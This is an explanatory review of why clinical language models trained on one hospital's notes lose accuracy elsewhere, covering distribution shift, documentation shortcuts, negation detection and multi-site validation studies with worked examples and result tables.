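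Published medical text is no substitute for notes either. Labruna and colleagues compared their Italian notes with a similar amount of text from research papers, theses, drug leaflets and medical websites. The published text had 4.0 million distinct words, compared with 1.2 million in the notes. Frequent terms in the notes included "mg/dl" and "absolute value", while the published text favoured more general words such as "patients" and "risk". A model trained on the published text would be exposed to more words, but to few of the clipped, repetitive phrases used in emergency department notes.

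Language can also affect notes within a country. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) found that notes about patients who did not speak English had shorter words, fewer proper nouns and a lower reading level than notes about English speakers. Clinicians may have written more simply for these patients or recorded less detail. If they recorded less, a model would have less information at a hospital where many patients need an interpreter.

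### Patients and hospitals with little data

Rural patients are the clearest gap. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Rural Proofing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that health AI developers under-represent rural communities in their data, designs and tests. It recommends that Kansas require state agencies to check high-impact AI tools against rural conditions, such as long distances and staff shortages, before adopting them. The memo does not measure how many notes come from rural hospitals.

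Rural patients who transfer to a city hospital appear in its notes. Those most likely to be missing are the patients a small hospital treats and sends home, such as a farm worker with a minor injury or an older person who spends two nights on the ward with pneumonia. A model used in a rural hospital would process notes about such patients every day.

Getting notes from more hospitals is slow, even for a funded and planned project. The Italian notes are part of a European project that asked ethics committees at 26 centres for approval. Seven had not approved it when Labruna and colleagues reported. Four Italian committees had objections that the project could not resolve, a Swiss committee refused over privacy, and two applications were still pending. Some committees took more than a year to decide.

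Projects with several hospitals also tend to select the best-equipped ones. Wang and colleagues chose sites that already had accessible notes, suitable computers and staff with experience of language software, and acknowledge that these requirements may exclude smaller institutions. The 13 research centres therefore probably differ less from one another than from a 25-bed hospital.

The most useful study still to be done would compare the same type of note, from the same years, at academic, community and critical access hospitals. A health system that owns all three, like the one in the southeastern United States, could do this without sharing any notes outside the system.

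## How a model learns one hospital's habits

A model trained on notes learns anything in them that helps it predict the outcome. This includes medical knowledge, such as the link between a high lactate level and death, and local habits, such as a heading that only one ward uses. Training reinforces both in the same way, and testing the model on other patients from the same hospital doesn't show which it is relying on.

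### What can change from one hospital to the next

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x is a note and y is the outcome, a shift can affect any of three probabilities: P(x), how often each kind of note occurs at a hospital; P(y), how common the outcome is; and P(y|x), the probability of the outcome for a patient with a given note.

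The distribution of the notes, P(x), changes when clinicians at different hospitals write differently. If clinicians at one hospital write "shortness of breath" and those at another write "SOB", the two terms mean the same thing, but a model trained on few examples of the abbreviation may miss the symptom. Much of the difference in wording between Melbourne and Latrobe is probably of this kind.

The frequency of the outcome, P(y), can differ between hospitals. Sepsis, for example, may affect a larger share of patients at a referral centre than at a small hospital that transfers its sickest patients.

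P(y|x) changes when the same words imply something different. "Admitted to the ward" suggests a fairly mild illness at a hospital that sends its sicker patients to intensive care, but much less so at a hospital with no intensive care unit. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), a model learned from obstetrics and gynaecology notes to judge whether a word about a patient was stigmatising, neutral or favourable. It often misjudged words that had a different tone in MIMIC-IV. Many of its other errors came from psychiatric evaluations, so the change of specialty may have mattered more than the change of hospital.

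These changes are linked, because P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x). If a disease is rarer at a new hospital, but notes about people with and without it look the same as at the original hospital, a patient with a given note is less likely to have the disease. The change in P(y) therefore also changes P(y|x).

Hospitals can also record the outcome differently. Suppose one hospital counts all deaths within 30 days and another counts only deaths within its own walls. The second hospital would record a patient who died after a transfer as a survivor. A model trained at the first hospital would then appear to overestimate the risk at the second, even if the patients, their notes and what happened to them were identical. Retraining the model on the second hospital's data would improve its score by training it not to predict deaths after transfer.

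### Fewer cases, more false alarms

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have a condition (a sensitivity of 0.80) and 10% of those who don't (a specificity of 0.90). Two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

| | 20% have the condition | 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 40 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 950 |
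| False alerts | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 160/240 = 67% | 40/135 = 30% |

Most alerts at the second hospital would be wrong, although the model tells the two groups of patients apart as well as before.

Predicted risks need a similar correction. Suppose the model, trained at the first hospital, gives a patient a 50% risk, which is odds of 1. The overall odds of having the condition are 20/80 = 0.25 at the first hospital and 5/95 = 0.053 at the second. Multiplying the patient's odds by the ratio of the second to the first gives 1 × 0.053/0.25 = 0.21, so the patient's risk at the second hospital is about 17%.

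This correction works only if notes about patients with the condition look the same at both hospitals, and so do notes about patients without it. The notes may differ if, for example, the second hospital sees milder cases, and the model may then miss more of them.

### How adding a hospital can add a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Suppose developers train a model on notes from 1,000 patients at hospital A, 200 of whom died, and 1,000 patients at hospital B, 50 of whom died. A template puts the word "Dispo" in every note from A, and no note from B contains it. A model that relies only on this word gives all of A's patients a high risk and all of B's a low one.

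Pairing each of the 250 patients who died with each of the 1,750 who survived gives 437,500 pairs. In the AUC, a pair with equal predicted risks counts as half correct.

| Patient who died | Patient who survived | Pairs | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (200) | From B (950) | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| From A (200) | From A (800) | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| From B (50) | From B (950) | 47,500 | 23,750 |
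| From B (50) | From A (800) | 40,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 437,500 | 293,750 |

The AUC on the pool is 293,750/437,500, or about 0.67. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50, so the word doesn't help a doctor at A tell which patients are in danger.

The word appears in all of A's notes, so it could not have become a shortcut if the developers had used only those. Adding B's notes created the link between the word and death. If the two hospitals' death rates later swapped, the same model would have an AUC of 0.33 on the pooled notes.

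Developers can break the link between hospital and outcome by giving some patients more weight than others in training. If each death at B counts 2.5 times and each death at A counts 0.625 times, both hospitals contribute the equivalent of 125 deaths. Slightly adjusting the survivors' weights then makes the two death rates equal. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents software for testing models against this kind of shift, reports that removing this link from the training data remains a strong baseline. But the model then depends heavily on B's 50 deaths, so any oddity in those notes affects it more.

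The best evidence that real models learn such shortcuts comes from chest X-rays. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues trained models on images from one hospital dataset, then added a second, and tested both versions on patients from the two datasets. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease in each dataset, and took the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second dataset lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose disease status could be guessed correctly from their hospital, and fell for the rest. Making the disease equally common in both datasets often helped, but not always.

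Notes can have the same problem. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied social history sections from the University of Washington and from MIMIC-III, a Boston dataset. Drug abuse was recorded in 41.1% of the Washington sections and 19.8% of the Boston ones. The gap probably reflects how researchers chose the notes rather than how common drug abuse was. A model can therefore learn a shortcut from how researchers assembled a dataset, even if the hospitals' patients are similar.

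The team trained models on samples in which 50% of the Washington sections and 20% of the Boston ones were positive, then changed this balance in the test data while keeping the overall share of positives constant. As more of the positive sections came from Boston, an ordinary model's AUPRC fell. The team's adjusted model was also given each section's hospital during training. For each new section, it averaged the predictions it would make if the text had come from each hospital. When the share of positives from Boston was highest, it scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher than the ordinary model, depending on how the team represented the text. When more of the positives came from Washington, it scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower, because the shortcut then helped the ordinary model.

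These losses are modest. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tried a more capable way of representing text, using Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, to turn the same sections into numbers for a simple classifier. The classifier's predictions were only slightly less sensitive to the change in balance than those from a plain list of words.

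Adding another hospital's data can also make a model less accurate even when there is no shortcut to learn, if that hospital's patients or records differ too much from those at the original hospital. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that adding coded intensive care data from other hospitals could raise or lower a model's accuracy at the original one.

### Which words give a hospital away

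Real notes contain many possible equivalents of "Dispo". *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) lists templates, section headings, repeated boilerplate, separators and local coding patterns among the features that can predict an outcome because of how a hospital documents care. In *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, a model that sorted one institution's operative notes gave high weight to "wish proceed" and "take operative". These are probably fragments of stock sentences about consent and taking the patient to the operating room. They carry little information about the surgery, and surgeons elsewhere may word them differently.

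A model can use a doctor's writing style as a shortcut when different doctors see different kinds of patients. If one cardiologist treats most of a hospital's heart failure patients and calls each of them "this pleasant gentleman", a model can learn to associate the phrase with heart failure. Abbreviations can create similar associations if only one department uses them.

Specialties also have their own habits. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) examined 5,201 labelled examples from a dataset on stigmatising language and found that the clinical specialty was more closely tied to the label than the patient's race or sex was. Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, trained models to decide whether a sentence in MIMIC-III meant the patient had a certain disease. Models trained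 on sentences about one specialty's diseases averaged an AUC of 0.92 on that specialty, but 0.83 on the others. All the sentences came from Beth Israel, so a model can perform worse on other specialties even within the same hospital.

Some words in a note predict an event because a doctor has already decided on it. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that notes may reveal care plans and the expected time of discharge. A model that predicts discharge from "home tomorrow" is repeating the doctor's plan, and will do worse at hospitals where doctors write their plans later or elsewhere in the record.

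Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, tried to remove these cues. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to find the discharge-related words their model relied on, then hid those words in the training notes and retrained the model. In preliminary tests, the new model's predictions were more cautious and better calibrated, but it did not consistently rank patients better. This would be expected if the hidden words were useful for prediction at the hospital where the model was trained. A developer who looks only at the AUC, which measures ranking, therefore has little reason to remove them.

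A broader approach is to delete repeated and templated text from the notes. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) describes TRACE, a tool for doing this, but does not establish whether models trained on the shortened notes work better at other hospitals.

### What doctors measure and what they leave out

The fact that a test was ordered can help a model predict an outcome even without the result, because doctors order tests when they are worried. How worried they have to be depends on the hospital. Among intensive care patients who did not receive vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), 63% at Beth Israel in Boston had a lactate measurement within 24 hours, compared with 10% at Methodist Le Bonheur in Memphis, so the test was a stronger sign of concern in Memphis.

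Researchers used coded data from both hospitals to predict which patients would need vasopressors. At the hospital where they were trained, models did best with both the test results and indicators of what staff had recently measured. Models with only the indicators generally did worst at the other hospital. Including the indicators in training and then ignoring them in use helped the models from Boston. During training, the indicators could account for some of the risk related to local measuring habits, so that less of it was attributed to the results themselves. The benefit was less clear for models from Memphis.

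These models did not use notes, but notes reflect the same choices. For example, a sentence about lactate shows that someone ordered the test, whatever the result.

Findings left out of a note are harder for a model to interpret. Where a template prompts doctors to list every symptom, a note that doesn't mention fever is unusual, and may mean the patient was too ill to answer questions. Where doctors record only what is abnormal, the same omission means the patient had no fever. P(y|x) therefore differs between the two settings, even if the notes match word for word.

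### Negation and the case of "afebrile"

Doctors spend much of a note ruling things out, so software has to interpret "no wheezing" as the absence of wheezing. NegEx, a widely used set of rules from 2001, searches for trigger phrases such as "no" and marks nearby medical terms as negated. Such rules did so well in published tests that many people considered the problem solved.

In *Negation's Not Solved*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) tested this on four collections of text. SHARP has radiology notes from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Group Health in Seattle. The i2b2 collection is mostly discharge summaries, and MiPACQ mixes Mayo notes with encyclopaedia articles and doctors' questions. The NegEx test set has six types of report from Pittsburgh, where its developers had also tested the original rules. The table gives F1 scores for the rules and for a model that learned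 from labelled examples.

| Tested on | NegEx rules | Model trained on the other three collections | Model trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | 62.3 | 79.0 | 93.5 |
| i2b2 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 93.6 |
| MiPACQ | 71.3 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| NegEx test set | 95.3 | 69.9 | – |

Training on more sources did not always improve performance. A model trained on i2b2 alone scored 95.4 on the NegEx test set, compared with 69.9 for the model trained on all three outside collections.

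The word "afebrile", meaning without fever, shows how hard it can be to find the cause of such failures. The negation is inside the word, so a rule that looks for a separate "no" will miss it. Khambete and colleagues describe this as a difference between hospitals, some of which use the word less often. But the original paper by Wu and colleagues describes a difference in labelling. The i2b2 annotators marked "afebrile" as a negated finding, while the annotators of the other three collections did not, because it has no separate negating word. The same software output would therefore be wrong in one collection and right in the others, and making the software better at reading notes would not fix this.

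Labelling explains only part of the gap. "Afebrile" accounted for 124 of 3,609 negated terms in one part of the i2b2 collection, and all words like it made up 8.3%. The type of note matters too. "Denies", as in "denies chest pain", was a useful cue in three of the collections but nearly useless in SHARP, partly because radiologists don't usually report what a patient said. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* cites earlier tests in which NegEx's precision averaged 97% across ten types of clinical text, but ranged from 19% to 84% across sections of pathology reports.

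Current models make few mistakes in detecting negation in familiar notes. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 English-language radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. GPT-5.3 Chat, given ten examples, had an F1 score of 0.974, and small models fine-tuned on 4,200 of the reports reached 0.982 to 0.985. The test reports came from the same three branches, so the scores don't show how well the fine-tuned models would do at other hospitals.

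The label's definition is still a local choice. Weng and colleagues grouped some speculation with negation to reduce false alerts. If a scan shows no stroke and the radiologist suggests an MRI to exclude a very recent one, the suggestion counts as negated. A hospital that wants to track recommended scans would label it differently.

### Rewriting notes as if another doctor had written them

One way to stop a model from relying on an author's style is to show it the same patient described in several styles. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. They call it causal because it assumes that the patient's condition and the author's style both shape the note, and that the link between author and condition may differ at another hospital.

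Ideally, every doctor would write a note about every patient. With N patients and K doctors, this would give N × K notes, each with its patient's original label. A cardiologist who tends to write "pleasant gentleman" would then use the phrase as often for patients with pneumonia as for those with heart failure, so it would no longer predict either diagnosis. The medical facts would still be predictive because they don't depend on which doctor writes the note.

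Nobody knows what another doctor would have written, so the team had to estimate it. For their main clinical results, they worked with vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent notes, rather than rewriting any text. Suppose Dr Adams wrote a patient's last progress note and discharge summary. The team looks for a second patient with similar medicines and laboratory results, for whom Adams wrote the last progress note but Dr Baker wrote the discharge summary. They subtract the vector for the second patient's progress note from the vector for that patient's discharge summary to get the change that came with Baker. They then add this change to the vector for the first patient's progress note to estimate the summary Baker would have written.

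HealthITAnalytics' *Data Augmentation May Improve LLM Generalization on Clinical Notes* describes another version of the method, in which a language model rewrites the text itself, using notes about similar patients as examples of the other author's style.

Both versions depend on finding similar patients. If Baker mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always records it, a careless imitation of its notes might add false blood pressure readings for patients who don't have the condition, and the model would then learn from those readings.

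Feder and colleagues trained their models on MIMIC-III and tested them on notes from other sources. On average, the method raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 for finding medical conditions in the 2010 i2b2 notes. It also helped a model recognise the sections of another hospital's notes when the headings were missing. It did not improve results on MIMIC-III for either task, which makes sense if a hospital's writing style is a useful clue within its own notes.

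The 2010 test may have been easier than using a model at a new hospital. Feder and colleagues list its sources as Partners HealthCare, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Wu and colleagues list Beth Israel instead of Veterans Affairs. If Wu and colleagues are right, some of the test notes came from the hospital that supplied the training data.

In a third task, which used notes from Partners alone, models had to find personal details left in de-identified text. Using a language model to generate extra notes with patient matching raised the F1 score from 66.9 to 71.9. Giving patients different weights in training, a much simpler technique, raised it to 70.0. Generating extra notes without matching patients gave 66.5, slightly below the original score, so the gain did not come merely from having more text.

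The method imitates only the styles of staff at Beth Israel, so any habit they share, such as a hospital-wide template, would stay in every version of the note even if the imitation improved.

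## What happened when note-based models were moved to other hospitals

A model that relies on one hospital's habits should do worse at another, but how much worse varies widely between tests. Many of these tests date from before 2025 and used small models, each built for a single task. Few included a community hospital.

### Deaths in intensive care

One early exception is *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing* (Marafino, Park and colleagues, 2018). It used records of 101,196 intensive care patients, 10.4% of whom died in hospital, from two academic centres, UCSF and Beth Israel, and from Mills-Peninsula Medical Center, a 403-bed community hospital in Burlingame, California.

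The team built three kinds of model to predict these deaths, all using logistic regression, which estimates risk from a weighted sum of the inputs. The simplest used only the highest and lowest value of each vital sign and laboratory test from the first 24 hours in intensive care. The second used every value, so it could account for whether a patient was getting better or worse. The third added the 1,000 most frequent terms in the hospital's notes from the same 24 hours, weighted by TF-IDF. It used the logarithm of each term's count so that copied passages would matter less.

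The team trained each kind of model at one hospital and tested it at the other two. For each pair of hospitals, the table gives one AUC for each direction of transfer, with the lower figure first. The paper is inconsistent about which hospital was the training site, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which direction.

| Pair of hospitals | Highest and lowest values | All values | All values and notes |
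|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF and Beth Israel | 0.838, 0.867 | 0.876, 0.888 | 0.897, 0.923 |
| UCSF and Mills-Peninsula | 0.604, 0.781 | 0.801, 0.823 | 0.878, 0.894 |
| Beth Israel and Mills-Peninsula | 0.714, 0.729 | 0.803, 0.814 | 0.854, 0.857 |

Adding notes improved the AUC in every transfer. The gain was 0.043 to 0.077 when the community hospital was one of the pair, and 0.021 to 0.035 between the two academic centres. This is the opposite of what we would expect if notes were the part of the record most specific to each hospital, since they would then have helped least between different types of hospital. However, the models without notes had more room to improve in transfers involving the community hospital, which may explain some of the difference.

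The words that most affected the predictions probably mean much the same in any intensive care unit. "Pupils fixed", "coagulopathy" (a failure of blood clotting) and "ECMO" (a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs) raised the predicted risk, while "awake" and "extubated" lowered it. A note written just before a death could reveal the outcome, so the team repeated the analysis with only the patients who survived the first 24 hours and found similar gains.

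It is hard to tell how much accuracy the models lost by moving, because the closest figure to a model's score at its own hospital is an AUC of 0.922 for a model trained and tested on patients from all three hospitals. The calibration results are also for this kind of pooled model, so they don't show whether a model from one hospital would predict the right number of deaths at another. Mills-Peninsula is larger than most American hospitals, and a hospital that sends its sickest patients elsewhere would have little use for such a model. Marafino and colleagues warn that good results at any one hospital are not guaranteed.

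### Readmission at four New York hospitals

A later study shows that a model can do badly even at a hospital that helped to train it. Rahman and colleagues trained their readmission model, ClinicLLM, on notes from all four New York hospitals where they tested it, so this is not strict external validation. The table shows results for new patients from the second half of 2021.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
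|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training notes from the hospital | 102,275 | 51,545 | 4,502 | 3,451 |
| AUC after fine-tuning on all four hospitals' notes | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.512 |
| AUC after fine-tuning on the hospital's own notes | 0.740 | 0.732 | 0.716 | 0.572 |
| AUC after fine-tuning on similar notes from elsewhere | – | – | 0.679 | 0.500 |
| Calibration error, all four hospitals' notes | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
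| Calibration error, own notes | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

At Hospital 4, the shared model ranked patients barely better than chance. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks and actual readmission rates, was twice that at Hospital 1. Yet on a random sample of Hospital 4's earlier notes, it had an AUC of 0.709. Developers who tested it only on the random sample would have concluded that the model worked there.

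Having few training notes cannot be the whole explanation. Hospital 3 supplied only about 1,000 more notes than Hospital 4, and the model's AUC at Hospital 3 was 0.699. When the team fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, it still performed better at Hospital 1. The paper does not name the hospitals, so Hospital 4 could be a large hospital that happened to supply few notes.

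The team also measured perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts hidden words in a note. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and higher values mean worse prediction. The median for the later notes was 3.07 at Hospital 1, 3.01 at Hospital 2, 2.97 at Hospital 3 and 3.01 at Hospital 4. A hospital can calculate perplexity without labels, so it would be a convenient warning sign. But the model could not predict which patients would come back to Hospital 4, even though its perplexity there was similar to that at the other hospitals.

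Fine-tuning the model only on Hospital 4's notes raised its AUC there from 0.512 to 0.572 and roughly halved the calibration error. At Hospital 1, which had plenty of notes, local fine-tuning slightly lowered the AUC but improved calibration.

Training on similar notes from other hospitals did not improve predictions for later patients. The team represented each note as a vector and looked for notes from elsewhere that resembled those of Hospitals 3 and 4. This produced more than 100,000 notes for each hospital, about two-thirds of the full training set, so the selection was not very strict. Hospital 4's own notes could have made up only about 3% of its new training set. Results did improve on the random test, where the AUC at Hospital 4 rose from 0.709 to 0.748. The team also sorted all the notes into four groups of similar patients and fine-tuned a model on each. This lowered the AUC at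 every hospital except Hospital 3, where it rose by less than 0.01.

The paper does not give the number of test patients at each hospital. If Hospital 4 had the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, it would have had about 440, with about 60 readmissions. The margin of error on its AUC would then be about ±0.08. On that estimate, the gap between 0.709 and 0.512 is too large to be due to chance, but the improvement to 0.572 might be due to chance.

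The model also did worse with older and sicker patients. Its AUC was 0.808 for patients aged 18 to 35, 0.648 for those over 60, and 0.581 for those with the most serious other illnesses. The model could therefore score poorly at a hospital with mostly elderly patients even if staff there wrote notes exactly like those at Hospital 1.

### Heart failure at Yale's community hospitals

Models that extract a fact stated in the note have generally transferred to other hospitals better than ClinicLLM did. In *Automated Identification of Heart Failure with Reduced Ejection Fraction*, Nargesi, Adejumo and colleagues (2023) trained one on discharge summaries from Yale New Haven Hospital, a large academic centre, to identify patients whose left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat. The model can process up to 4,096 words of a summary, far more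 than ClinicLLM's 512 tokens.

The team tested the model at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, on MIMIC-III, and at four community hospitals in Yale's health system in Connecticut and Rhode Island. They checked its answers against an ultrasound scan of the heart in some tests and against a cardiologist's reading of the summary in others.

| Test notes | Number | Source of correct answer | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
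|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale New Haven | 3,976 | Scan | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Yale New Haven | 130 | Cardiologist | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Northwestern Medicine | 19,242 | Scan | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Yale community hospitals | 139 | Cardiologist | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| MIMIC-III | 146 | Cardiologist | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The model's AUC of 0.95 at the community hospitals is high, but its sensitivity there is less reassuring. On notes that a cardiologist had read, the model missed 9% of cases at the main hospital and 23% at the community hospitals. Only 70 of the 139 community notes described the condition, and the model missed about 16 of them. With so few cases, the true sensitivity at the community hospitals could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.85.

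Specificity was as high at the community hospitals as at the hospital where the model was trained. The model therefore seems to have predicted lower risks for community patients overall, so more true cases fell below the 0.5 cut-off that the team used at every hospital. A lower cut-off chosen on local notes might identify many of these cases, but a hospital could not tell from the AUC alone that it needed one.

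Nargesi and colleagues also simulated a hospital that keeps records differently. Yale's summaries often include the heart scan report, which practically contains the answer, but some hospitals don't insert these reports automatically. When the team deleted the reports from the test notes, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.94. The model could evidently use other information, such as the patient's medicines.

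### Surgery notes

Models that read operative notes are good candidates for transfer, because surgeons everywhere have to record much the same steps. In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained a model at the Cleveland Clinic's main campus to read heart surgery notes and fill in the entries that a national registry requires, such as whether the surgeon replaced or repaired a valve. Staff usually do this by hand.

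The model had an F1 score of 0.886 at the main campus and, without retraining, scored 0.924 at Fairview and 0.887 at Hillcrest, two satellite hospitals. Some surgeons work only at the satellites, so the test included authors whose notes were not in the training data. But all three hospitals belong to the same health system, and their notes had similar average lengths (580 to 601 words).

The satellites may also have had easier cases. Coronary bypass, which the model identified very well, made up about 46% of operations at the satellites and 35% at the main campus. The satellite scores cover only procedures that appeared in at least 5% of cases. For rarer procedures, the model's F1 score was just 0.297 even at the main campus, and the satellites had too few to test. The satellite results are therefore little evidence of how well the model identifies rare operations, although small hospitals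 perform few of these.

Even software with hand-written rules can work well at other hospitals. In *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, Han, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested a system built at the Mayo Clinic on hip replacement notes from the universities of Michigan and Iowa. The system uses keywords to identify the surgical approach (the direction from which the surgeon reached the joint) and the fixation (whether cement holds the implant in place). At Mayo, it was right about the approach in 99.2% of cases and about the fixation in 90.7%. In Michigan, before anyone changed the rules, the figures were 96.6% and 95.7%.

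The team calls this task inherently portable because surgeons at different hospitals use the same keywords and the same simple rules apply. If a note mentions cement for the thigh bone part but not for the socket, the fixation is hybrid. If the note never mentions cement, the system defaults to no cement.

That last rule inflates the accuracy figures. In Iowa's test set, 49 of 50 implants had no cement, so a program that always answered "uncemented" would have been right 98% of the time. The system was also 98% accurate, and it got the one hybrid case wrong. Michigan's test set is a fairer measure of the system because 30 of its 256 cases were hybrid. The system identified 23 of them before local changes and 26 afterwards, which is still a good result.

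The errors show how local habits can affect even simple rules. Michigan surgeons sometimes wrote that they had cemented the implant into the "femur", a word missing from the system's list of terms for that part of the implant. They also used "posterior THA precautions" (THA is total hip arthroplasty, or hip replacement) to indicate a posterior approach, but the system treated "precautions" as a sign of uncertainty. In Iowa, the team had to change the default answer for the implant's materials to match what local surgeons used most, because the Mayo rules contained an assumption about which implants are common, much as a trained model would.

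### Epilepsy notes and a network of disease-finding programs

The epilepsy models from the University of Pennsylvania were almost as good at copying out phrases about seizures from specialists' notes in Michigan as from notes in Pennsylvania. They were less accurate in Michigan at deciding whether a patient was free of seizures. On the 100 Michigan notes that Xie and colleagues used, the models' agreement with a human reader on this decision was 0.12 lower than on the Pennsylvania notes.

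A patient counted as seizure-free after a year without a seizure, or after none since the last visit if that was less than a year ago. Deciding this takes more interpretation than copying a phrase, because a model has to combine several statements, and a doctor in Michigan may arrange them differently.

The Pennsylvania software had to be adapted because it looked for sections headed "History of Present Illness" or "Interval History", and some Michigan notes had neither. The team added other search phrases, such as "the patient was last seen", but 15% of the resulting passages still lacked some of the correct information. A hospital that installed the original software unchanged might have had much worse results, even if the language models themselves worked well. The Michigan reader also judged the models' answers instead of labelling the notes independently, which may have raised the scores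 slightly.

*Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* reports similar results on a larger scale. It describes six programs that search records for patients with a particular condition, so that researchers can study those patients' genes. Teams in eMERGE, a network of US research sites, added text searches to existing programs that had relied mainly on coded data. A lead site built each new version, and at least one other site checked it by reading patients' charts.

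| Condition | Precision before and after adding text | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic sinus inflammation | 76% → 78–83% | 97% → 100% |
| Lupus | 99% → 96% | 79% → 91% |
| Overlap of asthma and chronic lung disease | 90% → 91% | 38% → 54% |
| Inherited high cholesterol | 96–98% → 74–96% | – |
| Atopic dermatitis (eczema) | 73–79% → 72–84% | 51–54% → 63–75% |

The sixth program, for unusual heart rhythms, had a precision of 80% to 100%, depending on the type of rhythm. Text usually helped find more patients but sometimes also increased false positives. The paper names lupus as the only condition where performance got worse, but its figures for inherited high cholesterol also include a large drop.

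Adding text improved the program for asthma and chronic lung disease overall, but made it perform worse at its second site. The network's researchers suspect the drop came from how the program used counts of features. These counts rise when a hospital's staff write more notes about each patient or copy notes more often, even if the patients are no sicker. The researchers name differences between documents as the main reason that performance varied.

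These figures are for programs that the sites had adjusted, so they reflect performance after local work. Most of that work came early. The heart rhythm program took 11 months to develop and validate, but other sites then needed only one to three weeks to install it.

### Two recent declines

Recent models that extract facts can also lose accuracy at other hospitals. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* (2025) describes a model that assigns standard codes for the type and severity of injury from trauma patients' records. On 244 patients at an outside hospital, Chongqing Emergency Center in China, its accuracy fell from 0.897 to 0.713 and its AUC from 0.997 to 0.859. The error rate rose from 10% to 29%, although the paper calls the decrease in performance slight. The outside data included 83 different codes, so many of them must have had very few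 patients. Small differences in how the two hospitals apply a code could also produce many apparent errors.

The decline was much smaller in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* (2025), which tested a fine-tuned model on reports of heart scans. Reports from outside the main campus had summaries about a third shorter, and the patients had a different mix of conditions. On these reports, the model's average F1 score for finding 29 heart conditions was 0.78, slightly lower than at the main campus. Once it had found a condition, it almost always identified how certain and how severe the radiologist thought it was, with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.96.

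### A return to Latrobe

An earlier self-harm model's AUPRC fell from 0.85 at the Royal Melbourne Hospital to 0.78 at Latrobe, a regional hospital, and Chen and colleagues tried to explain the drop. The most informative recent test is *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, in which Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026) built a new system for the same task and tested it at both hospitals.

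The system first uses a large language model to pick out notes that might describe self-harm. This leaves 5% to 7% of the notes but keeps at least 96% of the real cases. The language model then rereads these notes and writes down the evidence, including the method of self-harm and a short summary. Finally, a logistic regression model uses the original note and the written evidence to decide whether each is a case of self-harm. The team trained this last model only on notes from the Royal Melbourne.

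| Test notes | AUPRC | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Melbourne, 2012–2017 | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.840 | 0.815 |
| Royal Melbourne, 2018–2022 | 0.881 | 0.981 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Latrobe, 2012–2017 | 0.884 | 0.990 | 0.813 | 0.838 |
| Latrobe, 2018–2022 | 0.879 | 0.989 | 0.801 | 0.836 |
| Sunshine, 2019–2022 | 0.816 | 0.985 | 0.710 | 0.846 |

With the new system, the loss at Latrobe almost disappeared and stayed small on later patients, even though a typical triage note there was about twice as long as one at the Royal Melbourne (43 tokens compared with 21). The new system differs from the old one in several ways, so it is hard to be sure which change reduced the loss. One plausible reason is that the language model's summaries describe patients from both hospitals in the same vocabulary, which would make the last stage depend less on how local nurses write.

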